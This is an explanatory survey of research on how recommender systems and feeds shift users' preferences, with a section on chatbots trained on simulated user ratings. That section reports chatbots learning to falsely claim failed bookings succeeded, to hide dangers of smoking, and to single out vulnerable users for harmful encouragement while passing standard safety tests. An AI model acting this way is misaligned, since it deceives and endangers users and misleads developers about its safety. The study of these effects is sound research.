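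Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, so it is no surprise that the users became polarised. They based the effect on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they acknowledge that it is greatly simplified. The simulation can't show how strongly real people would respond. They designed it to test what a learner does when such an effect exists, and nobody programmed the policy to show people what they disliked. Krueger and colleagues likewise say that the shift in their news feed happens "by construction". They were testing whether a change in the training method would make the shift faster or larger.

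Another result is harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a crude rule that recommends ten items at random and then recommends only from the source with the most clicks per item. The rule earned a similar reward, which suggests that a safer policy would have earned nearly as much as the trained one. But the rule also polarised users somewhat as a side effect, because about three of the ten random items come from the opposing side.

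### Taking the path through opinions out of the reward

Engineers could try to remove the incentive by not crediting the system with reward it gets by changing users' opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate" variables, such as someone's political beliefs. These variables are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to say what they ought to be.

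A path-specific objective scores each recommendation by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable developed as it would have under some default. The default could be a trusted policy (such as random recommendations), a rule for how tastes usually develop, or no change. The table applies the no-change default to the strong-left user from the worked sum.

| Plan for 30 items | Expected clicks | Clicks credited with opinions fixed |
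|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 right-wing, then 27 left-wing | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| 7 right-wing, then 23 left-wing | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| 12 right-wing, then 18 left-wing | 14.7 | 8.4 |

The plan with seven right-wing items still gets the most clicks, but only 9.9 of them count in training, so showing left-wing items throughout scores higher.

The system can still respond when users change for other reasons. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing a person off the short path and into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed could offer more politics to a user who became interested in it independently of the feed, as long as the feed had an up-to-date measure of her interests.

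Farquhar and colleagues tried all three defaults in Krueger's simulated news feed. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped it, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. Context swapping did worse in the same comparison. It reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

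The extra training time is a small part of what the method requires. Engineers also need a causal diagram of how the feed affects users, a default, and at least a partial measurement of users' opinions, and someone has to decide which opinions are delicate.

Experiments also can't measure these effects more than one step ahead. To fill in the last column of the table for a real person, researchers would have to show her seven right-wing items and then observe what she would have clicked on if the items had never affected her opinions. Randomly assigning people to different feeds doesn't solve this, because anyone who sees the items is also exposed to their effects. Engineers therefore have to rely on simulations or assumptions about how people change.

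### Long-horizon training in production

In 2025 and 2026, several companies published accounts of training recommender systems to increase engagement well after the next click. Most of the methods they describe in detail are simpler than full reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward over time.

At Spotify, the stated aim is to help listeners form lasting habits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) gives the score that the company uses to rank podcasts a user hasn't heard before:

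score = P(discovery | impression) × E[active days over 60 days | discovery]

The first term is the chance that a user who sees the podcast will try it. The second is the number of days she is expected to listen to it over 60 days if she does, counting the day she tries it. A podcast with a 10% chance of being tried and three expected days of listening scores 0.30. Another with a 6% chance and eight expected days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher even though users are less likely to try it.

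Spotify used to wait 60 days to learn how well a new podcast kept its listeners. Its newer method updates the estimate as each day's listening data comes in. In a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users, the method produced 7% more active days per recommendation seen, though slightly fewer recommendations led users to try a podcast. Spotify then adopted it for all users.

This objective rewards changing users, at least in their behaviour, because a listening habit is a change. But the score credits a podcast only with later listening to the same podcast, so it would not reward the strategy in the political simulation, where the feed shows one kind of item to get more clicks on another.

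Pinterest rewards a recommendation for what users do afterwards, including what they do with other items. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that adds up saves, downloads and screenshots during the rest of the session, giving less weight to later ones. The company has deployed rewards of this general kind in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. An earlier Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), reports a two-month test of ranking items by whether users would return to them after saving them. The test had about 12 million users in each group, and clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

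Another of Pinterest's rewards gives double weight in training to examples where a user engages with an item unlike her established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases" (roughly, areas of interest) rose by 0.18%. The reward explicitly encourages users to widen their interests, but the result doesn't show whether their tastes changed or they discovered something they would always have liked.

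Pinterest also has a selection step outside the model. Engineers tune the weights on the model's predictions to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement roughly constant. An investigator who examined only the model's training would miss this source of long-term incentives.

According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix gives more weight in training to viewing that has been associated with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged over time. Early experiments with reinforcement learning brought further gains, but Netflix left it for future work because training was too expensive.

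Other companies have tested reinforcement learning on large numbers of users. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained a system on the long-run value of the relationship between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention rose by 0.021% when 20% of users on Kuaishou's short-video feed received the system. Kuaishou has also tested a satisfaction-based ranking in its search service. *SaFRO* (2026) compares this ranking with two earlier reinforcement learning methods designed for retention.

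*RecoMind* (2025) provides the most direct comparison between long and short horizons. In a test involving 40 million users of a video platform, it compared a policy trained on the whole session with one that maximised only the next response. The longer horizon increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

Gains of this size give operators a good reason to use longer horizons. They don't show that the system changed anyone's preferences, since people might watch more because the system ordered the videos better. These reports also come from companies that chose to publish, so they can't show how common long-horizon training is across the industry.

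### Training chatbots on users' approval

Chatbot developers can create a similar incentive by training on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

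In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. As in the media feed, the chatbot's message affects the later rating by changing what the user does.

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users are vulnerable. In conversations that resembled therapy, just 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to identify them from background information about them and encouraged them in behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. About 20 in every 1,000 conversations would involve vulnerable users, so average results would look almost normal. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed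 no difference from the original model. Investigators should therefore examine results separately for different kinds of user, using conversations like those in training.

Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up 75% of it, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbots' scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

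These experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. This finding makes the general mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't show that chatbots would learn to target vulnerable people.

The therapy conversations lasted one exchange, so the chatbot needed no long-term plan to learn harmful behaviour. Training over as many as ten steps did not clearly make the behaviour worse, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. An investigator can't rule out harm just because a system's horizon is short. A myopic objective will reward harmful behaviour if users can be led to approve of it straight away. Even a recommender with no incentive to change its users may shift their preferences as a side effect.

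## Estimating preference change before release

An operator may know that its training objective rewards changing users' preferences without knowing how much a new policy would change them, or in which direction. Releasing the policy would show this, but only after the preferences had changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose forecasting the change from records of how users responded to earlier policies.

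### From old records to a forecast

The operator already has logs of the lists of items it showed each user, called slates, and of what the user chose from each slate. To infer preferences from these logs, the researchers have to assume a choice model, which is a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one:

P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × value of x to the user)

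The larger β is, the more reliably people pick what they value most. Suppose a user named Nora values news at 1 and sport at 0, and her slate contains equal amounts of both. She chooses news 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4.

The researchers then train a neural network on the logs. The network estimates Nora's preferences at the next step from everything she has seen and chosen so far. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the training procedure uses the choice model to turn it into a prediction of her next choice and corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. If Nora picks sport more and more often from evenly mixed slates, the network can only fit her choices by inferring that her preferences have moved towards sport. Over many users, it learns how preferences tend to move after different slates.

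To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers take Nora's record and add a slate the new policy would show her. They draw a choice from the network's prediction, add it to the record as if she had made it, and repeat until the end of the period. They simulate many such futures and average the preferences the network infers.

A forecast that starts from today can miss harm that the old policy has already done. If the old feed has pushed everyone to an extreme, a new feed that would have done the same will seem to change nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore also train networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from her record, and then to simulate the new policy from there. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forward ones.

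### Measuring the shift

The researchers compare the forecast with preferences they have some reason to trust, such as the user's initial preferences or her natural preference shift. The latter ideally means how her tastes would develop if she could see and consider everything available. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a feed of random items.

They define the distance between the preferences under a policy, π, and the trusted or "safe" preferences as:

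D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user chooses at step t, and u_t is her preferences at that step. Their product is the item's value to someone with those preferences, and E is again an average over possible histories. The formula therefore measures how much less the user's choices would have been worth to her if her preferences had developed safely.

In the researchers' test, every item and every preference is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose Nora starts at 130°, and a policy moves her to 270°, where she chooses an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 to her now but only cos 140° = −0.77 by her initial preferences, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from her initial preferences. If a random feed would have moved her to 100°, the item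 is worth −0.98 by her natural preferences, and the step adds 1.98 to the distance from those.

Carroll and colleagues compared four policies on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The distances in the table follow from their published totals.

| Policy | Engagement | Worth by initial preferences | Distance from initial | Worth by natural preferences | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
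| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 3.72 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | 7.57 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 2.59 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | −0.93 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon policy produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would not have valued at all at the start. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences about half as much.

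The penalised policies maximise engagement minus a multiple of each distance:

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

If both multiples are a third, this measure is the average of the three kinds of worth in the table. It is 2.11 for the ordinary long-horizon policy and 5.35 for the penalised one.

The penalised policy's engagement is 30% lower than the ordinary long-horizon policy's, a difference Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. That is a large drop for companies that publish papers about gains of a fraction of a percent. Compared with the myopic policy, however, the drop is only 8%.

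Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative. The penalised policy's value of −0.93 means that users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. D can also be zero when preferences have changed. If Nora's preferences move from 130° to 170° and she chooses an item at 150°, the item is worth the same by both sets of preferences, so D is zero despite the 40° shift. An investigator should therefore examine the forecast preferences as well as D.

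### How far to trust the forecast

With real users, the operator would have only the network's estimates. For the ordinary long-horizon policy, the network estimated the distance from initial preferences at 4.30 when it was actually 7.57, and the distance from natural preferences at 3.53 when it was actually 8.58. It still ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones. These estimates are therefore more useful for choosing between policies than for checking one against a fixed limit, such as the caps that Kanwal and Tran propose. With a cap of 5, for example, the ordinary long-horizon policy would pass even though both true distances exceed the cap.

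The network's simulated users were also good enough to train a policy on. A penalised policy trained only on them scored 5.17 on the three-part average when the researchers tested it with the true preferences, close to the 5.35 of the policy trained on the "real" users.

The test conditions favoured the method. The test used 10,000 records of ten choices each. Half of the records came from a policy that showed a random mix of items 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of evidence about random feeds. A real operator's logs might contain very little such evidence, and a new policy might lead users into histories unlike any in the logs.

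The simulated users also followed the choice model the method assumed. The estimates held up when Carroll and colleagues made the assumed model somewhat wrong, and got worse when they made it more wrong. A wrong choice model tends to predict new choices badly, which gives researchers some warning. But different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, so even perfect predictions wouldn't guarantee the network had found the right preferences.

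The researchers built the environment to reward manipulation. Simulated users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 270°, so a policy could get more reward by moving preferences there. Under a random feed, preferences drifted towards 80°. The 7.57 shows that the measure can detect manipulation when it happens, but it isn't an estimate of how much manipulation happens on real services. Carroll and colleagues note that some real settings may not reward manipulation.

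A random feed is also a questionable substitute for having no recommender. Someone without a recommender might talk to friends or read a newspaper, whereas a random feed shows whatever people upload. If two-thirds of a video service's catalogue were gambling streams, a random feed would show Sam mostly gambling streams, and the method would count any resulting taste for them as natural.

### Narrowing without a long-term aim

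The myopic policy changed users' preferences although its training did not reward it for doing so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) shows how ordinary feedback could cause this. The simulated user has a positive or negative level of interest in each item and is more likely to click when that level is higher. For some items, a click raises the user's interest slightly and ignoring the item lowers it. Researchers also call this kind of loop preference amplification.

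In the simulation, an interest of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of a click. Suppose each click adds 0.01 to the interest and each missed click subtracts 0.01. The average change per showing is then 0.62 × 0.01 − 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0024. This change is tiny, but it grows as clicks become more likely. After roughly 300 showings, the mild liking has become a strong one, with an interest of 2 and an 88% chance of a click. A mild dislike that starts at −0.5 also becomes strong, and the chance of a click falls from 38% to 12%.

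The recommender affects how quickly this happens. A feed that always shows the user's five favourite items can show one of them 300 times in 300 rounds. A feed that picks five at random from 100 items would need about 6,000 rounds to show a given item that often. Better predictions can therefore make interests narrow faster. Jiang and colleagues ran five policies for 5,000 rounds. Interests moved fastest under a policy with access to which items reinforced themselves most strongly, and next fastest under one with access only to the user's current interests. They moved more slowly under two algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random selection.

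Adding some randomness to a good policy usually slows the process, but it can also speed it up by uncovering strongly self-reinforcing items. Jiang and colleagues find it more dependable to limit how often a user sees each item and to keep adding new ones, so that the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time. If it grows more slowly, the system must repeat some item without limit.

This depends on how a user's interest responds to exposure. Interest grows without limit only if, on average, exposure keeps raising it once it is high, which isn't true of someone who gets bored. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't usually know how real users' interests develop.

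In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started their simulation from real Amazon purchases and found that recommendations made each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on fewer products. For example, if ten people who each buy a different product all start buying the same coffee as well, their baskets become more varied but also more alike.

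Largely the same team then revised half of this finding. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added listening records from the music service Last.fm and varied the share of choices that simulated users took from recommendations, from none to all. After two simulated years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more diverse consumption, especially in music. Heavy reliance gave users a more diverse start, but month-by-month tracking showed that individual diversity fell at every level of reliance.

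That decline can't all be attributed to the recommender, because the levels of reliance included zero. Users at that level were programmed to ignore recommendations and choose mostly from popular products and things they had bought before, so they would have narrowed without any recommender. Comparing the levels shows the recommender's contribution better than the trend over time does.

The measure can also overstate how diverse a person's consumption is. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. For individuals, they count only items the person has consumed, so someone who buys only two products, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse. Under one algorithm, Last.fm listeners appeared to diversify because they divided their attention more evenly among music they already played.

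The effect on total demand depended on the algorithm and the catalogue. Under one algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Coffee, the bestseller in one example, sold 36% more when users followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%. An algorithm that recommended products similar to earlier purchases shifted some demand to niche products. In music, total demand changed much less.

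### Whether clicks come from understanding or exploitation

A new algorithm that earns more clicks might have learned what users like, or how to get them to click on things they like less. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark called Mirror to distinguish the two. It first shows each simulated user every item alone and records how likely a click is, which gives the user's initial preferences. It then trains an algorithm on those users' responses and lets it recommend items to them. Finally, it measures the click rate and the share of clicks that went to the users' initial favourites. If the click rate rises while that share falls, the algorithm may be exploiting users.

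One example uses the decoy effect, in which people find an option more attractive when they see it beside a similar but worse one. A traveller can choose between a fast, expensive option, which she prefers, and a slow, cheap one. The decoy is a third option that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one.

| Order shown | Average click rate | Share of clicks on the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite first | 25.6% | 49.9% |
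| Slow option and its decoy first | 26.4% | 24.2% |

The second order gets 3% more clicks and halves the favourite's share. Some of that loss comes from moving the favourite to third place, where fewer people look. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the decoy with a reasonable middle option. Moving the favourite down then cut its share by more than half, but total clicks stayed the same. So in this example the extra clicks came from the decoy.

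They combine the two measurements into a manipulation score:

score = exp(max[(F_U − F)/(F_U + F), 0] + max[(C − C_U)/(C_U + C), 0])

F is the favourites' share of clicks and C is the click rate. The subscript U marks the same quantities under an unbiased order, which ranks items by initial preference. A score of 1 means no sign of manipulation. For the decoy, the first term is 0.35 and the second is 0.02, so the score is exp(0.37), or about 1.4.

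Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which is a weakness because an algorithm can get a high score by burying people's favourites even if this gains it few clicks. This happened when Zhu and colleagues tested three algorithms on simulated users modelled on real web searches.

| Ranking | Click rate | Favourites' share | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
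| DeepFM, which scores each item separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM, which also scores separately but trains on pairs | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Whatever order gets the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

LambdaFM has a higher manipulation score than SetRank but a slightly lower click rate. LambdaFM could just be worse at finding what people like. The manipulation score and click rate are more informative separately than combined.

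An algorithm's training data mattered as much as its design. All three algorithms tended to become more manipulative as more of that data came from the click-maximising ranking. With almost no such data, SetRank gave favourites a larger share than the other two algorithms did. A capable algorithm can evidently learn either to serve people's preferences or to bypass them.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained two networks to predict the clicks of simulated users, who saw one item at a time. Half of the training data came from a planner that chose topics for the clicks they would bring over the whole session. The network that took account of earlier clicks in the session got a click rate of 38.3%, against 37.3% for the one that didn't. But only 32% of its clicks went to favourites, against 53% for the other, and it shifted users' preferences nearly twice as far. It behaved much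 like the planner, even though its training rewarded accurate click predictions and nothing longer-term. An investigator who finds a myopic objective should therefore ask which system produced the training data.

The benchmark treats a user's initial favourites as what she really wants, so it would count a welcome discovery as manipulation. It also needs every user to rate every item in isolation, which is impractical outside a simulation. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the experiments with real data that real users can be manipulated, but those experiments tested models of users. If a model overestimates how much people's clicks depend on the order of a list, the benchmark will too.

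### Users who steer their own feeds

People know that recommenders record their responses, but methods that infer preferences from logs usually assume that a person's response depends only on the item and what she likes. In a qualitative study, *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), users understood recommenders well enough to predict what the systems would do.

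Suppose Nora sees a cat video that would give her one point of enjoyment. She expects that if she clicks, her next ten items will all be cat videos, worth 0.2 points each because she'll soon be sick of them. If she scrolls past, she expects ten varied items worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives her 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 points, and scrolling past gives her 10 × 0.5 = 5. So she scrolls past, and the log records a skip even though she likes cat videos.

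Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed the results of 657. The player picked songs at random throughout, so nothing participants did affected what they heard next. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing new.

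In a draft with fuller results, Cen and colleagues report that the group told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while the group told about listening time rated 6.4. The third group's average was about halfway between. Because participants were assigned at random, the groups probably had similar tastes, so an analyst who judged their enthusiasm for music by how many songs they rated would be badly wrong. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because it is harder to distort or because five minutes was too short to reveal a difference.

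The researchers also told half of the participants at the outset to expect personal recommendations at the end, without asking for any particular behaviour. These participants rated 3.8 more songs than the others and skipped 3.1 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system more about their tastes, rather than just to do what they thought the researchers wanted.

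In a survey afterwards, one participant admitted to giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk: "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, browsed privately or kept several accounts. It isn't clear how common this is. According to the draft, about 20% of participants clearly reported steering real services and another 38% gave ambiguous answers, but the abstract of the May 2024 version gives the figure as nearly half.

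This is a serious problem for forecasts like those of Carroll and colleagues, because their choice model leaves out what users believe about the recommender. Suppose a new policy stops flooding people with whatever they last clicked on. Once Nora notices, she starts clicking on the cat videos she had been avoiding. Her tastes haven't changed, but a network trained on the old logs would infer that she has come to like them. It could also miss a real change in her tastes that she was hiding.

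An operator could tell a random sample of users that nothing they do in a particular session will affect later recommendations, keep that promise, and compare their choices with everyone else's. If the choices differ, the logs partly record people's attempts to influence later recommendations, and collecting more logs of the same kind won't fix that.

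## Auditing a live system from outside

People outside a company can study a running recommender without the company's logs or code by recording what it shows. This became harder when Twitter withdrew academics' free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers now mostly set up test accounts, ask users to donate copies of their feeds, or use the law to demand data.

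Whatever method they use, auditors have to separate the algorithm's effect from what the user already wanted. If a man's YouTube homepage is full of far-right videos, YouTube may have steered him there, or he may have gone looking for them. Counting his clicks on recommendations won't show which. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of Amazon customers who look at winter gloves, see a hat recommended and click on it. Some would have searched for a hat anyway, so estimates that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity are probably too high. The true effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the recommender, but nobody can observe what they would have done.

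### Test accounts that follow recommendations

A test account, also called a sock puppet, is an automated account that records what a recommender shows a user who behaves in a given way. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 test accounts in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

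The researchers rated each video by the people who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing figures those people followed. If those people followed 80 figures on the right and 20 on the left, the slant is 0.6, just enough to count as very right.

The recommendations matched the accounts' politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of very-left ones. Following successive recommendations increased the share of very-right videos by 37% for very-right accounts, but there was no similar rise for very-left accounts. The like-minded videos hardly became more extreme, and their average slant for very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

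The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Although these shares are small, 36.1% of accounts came across at least one such recommendation, because the chance of seeing one grows with the number of steps. For example, an account with a 2% chance at each of 20 steps has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of seeing at least one.

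*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, the 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, concluded that YouTube leads users to "increasingly radical content". The published version found no meaningful increase in extremity, so it is the one to cite.

Test accounts let researchers control all the data a recommender has about a user, but the results can depend on how they build the accounts. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing lean, since even their centrist accounts were shown more right-leaning than left-leaning videos. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite, based on 360 bots. Each bot had its own Google account, whereas Haroon's accounts were not logged in. This difference may not explain the disagreement, but an investigator should check such details first.

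### Bots that share a real user's history

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared the videos reached by following recommendations with those a real person went on to watch. They chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of about 88,000 Americans. They took 93 of the histories from people who watched a lot of far-right news, a pattern found in only 1.12% of histories.

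For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The others followed fixed rules: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

gap = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos watched

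Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher means further right, and the bot that follows recommendations averages 0.08. The gap is 0.12, so the person chose videos further right than the algorithm would have supplied. If the bot had averaged 0.30, the gap would be −0.10, which would be evidence that the algorithm pushes viewers to the right.

The estimated gap was positive under all three rules. Before adjusting for what a person had watched, it was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 or 0.003, so thirty would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The gap was small for centrists.

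The same team tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

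Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because YouTube may have recommended many of the person's own 60 videos, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the taste that the study counts as the person's own. People also click selectively. If a homepage offers ten moderate videos and five far-right ones, and a man always picks from the five, a bot that clicks at random will look moderate beside him even though YouTube supplied everything he watched.

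### Why the two YouTube audits disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons are the same. Haroon's very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, and 65.5% of their first recommendations were very right, compared with 24.1% for centrist accounts. YouTube was giving the very-right accounts far more partisan material than a centrist sees, but less than they had been watching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to comparing recommendations with what accounts had been watching.

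The accounts also differed. No real person watches 100 videos of a single slant for exactly 30 seconds each. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trials that YouTube personalised differently for bots that weren't logged in. They also rated whole channels, while Haroon and colleagues rated single videos. An average can also hide rare events. A recommender could make most of what users see more moderate and still send a third of them to a conspiracy channel once.

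Neither result can settle what YouTube's recommendation algorithm did before 2019, because nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system to test it. YouTube changed the algorithm that year and claimed to have cut viewing of "borderline" material by 50–70%.

### Feeds donated by users

In data donation, real users let researchers copy their feeds, usually through a browser extension. These users can also answer questions about their feeds, including whether they wanted what they saw, which researchers can't learn from a test account.

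For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 usable responses.

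The averages below come from the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). The last column shows the effect divided by the standard deviation across users in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Latest posts | Engagement ranking | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 = none) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
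| Reader's change in feeling towards the other side (negative = worse) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts (−1 to +1), all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking therefore showed users angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have. Users said they wanted the posts it chose slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted its political posts less, so demand alone can't easily explain why it chose those. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service.

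Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted, out of the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, mostly because users rejected posts from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Because each user had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, this comparison can't show what a full ranking by stated preference would do.

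The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 posts one by one is unlike scrolling. They reported how each post made them feel at the time, which doesn't establish a lasting change in attitude.

A later donation study suggests how users' engagement can differ from their stated wishes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users of X and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, X's ranking tended to favour values that the users held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23)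 than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Participants' likes and reposts matched their values much better than their replies did. Perhaps people reply to argue, and the ranking then shows them more to argue with. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because only a few of the 961 recorded responses from 149 people were replies, and nobody has yet tested it by experiment.

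### How the baseline changes the answer

Amplification is the extra exposure that an item gets under a ranking compared with a stated baseline. The best-known measurement used Twitter's internal experiment, in which the company had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed since 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* defines amplification as:

amplification = (reach with ranking / reach without ranking) − 1

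Reach is the number of people who saw at least one of the posts, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups. Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified posts from Canada's Conservatives by 167% and posts from its Liberals by 43%. In the UK, it amplified Conservative posts by 176% and Labour posts by 112%. Ranking favored the larger right-wing party in six of the seven countries studied, though it generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

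A chronological feed is only one possible baseline, and it is biased towards people who post often. Suppose a party's posts take up 12 of every 100 places in a ranked feed. The table uses invented numbers to show how the measured amplification would vary with the baseline.

| Baseline | Party's places per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts from the whole service | 2 | +500% |
| Latest posts from followed accounts | 6 | +100% |
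| Posts that users say they want | 10 | +20% |
| Ranked feeds of politically balanced accounts | 15 | −20% |

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the 2024 US election, used a baseline of the last kind. It lists Elon Musk among the most "de-amplified" people in the feeds of left-leaning test accounts, meaning that those accounts saw Musk less than balanced accounts did. X could still have been showing Musk's posts to both groups far more often than a chronological feed would.

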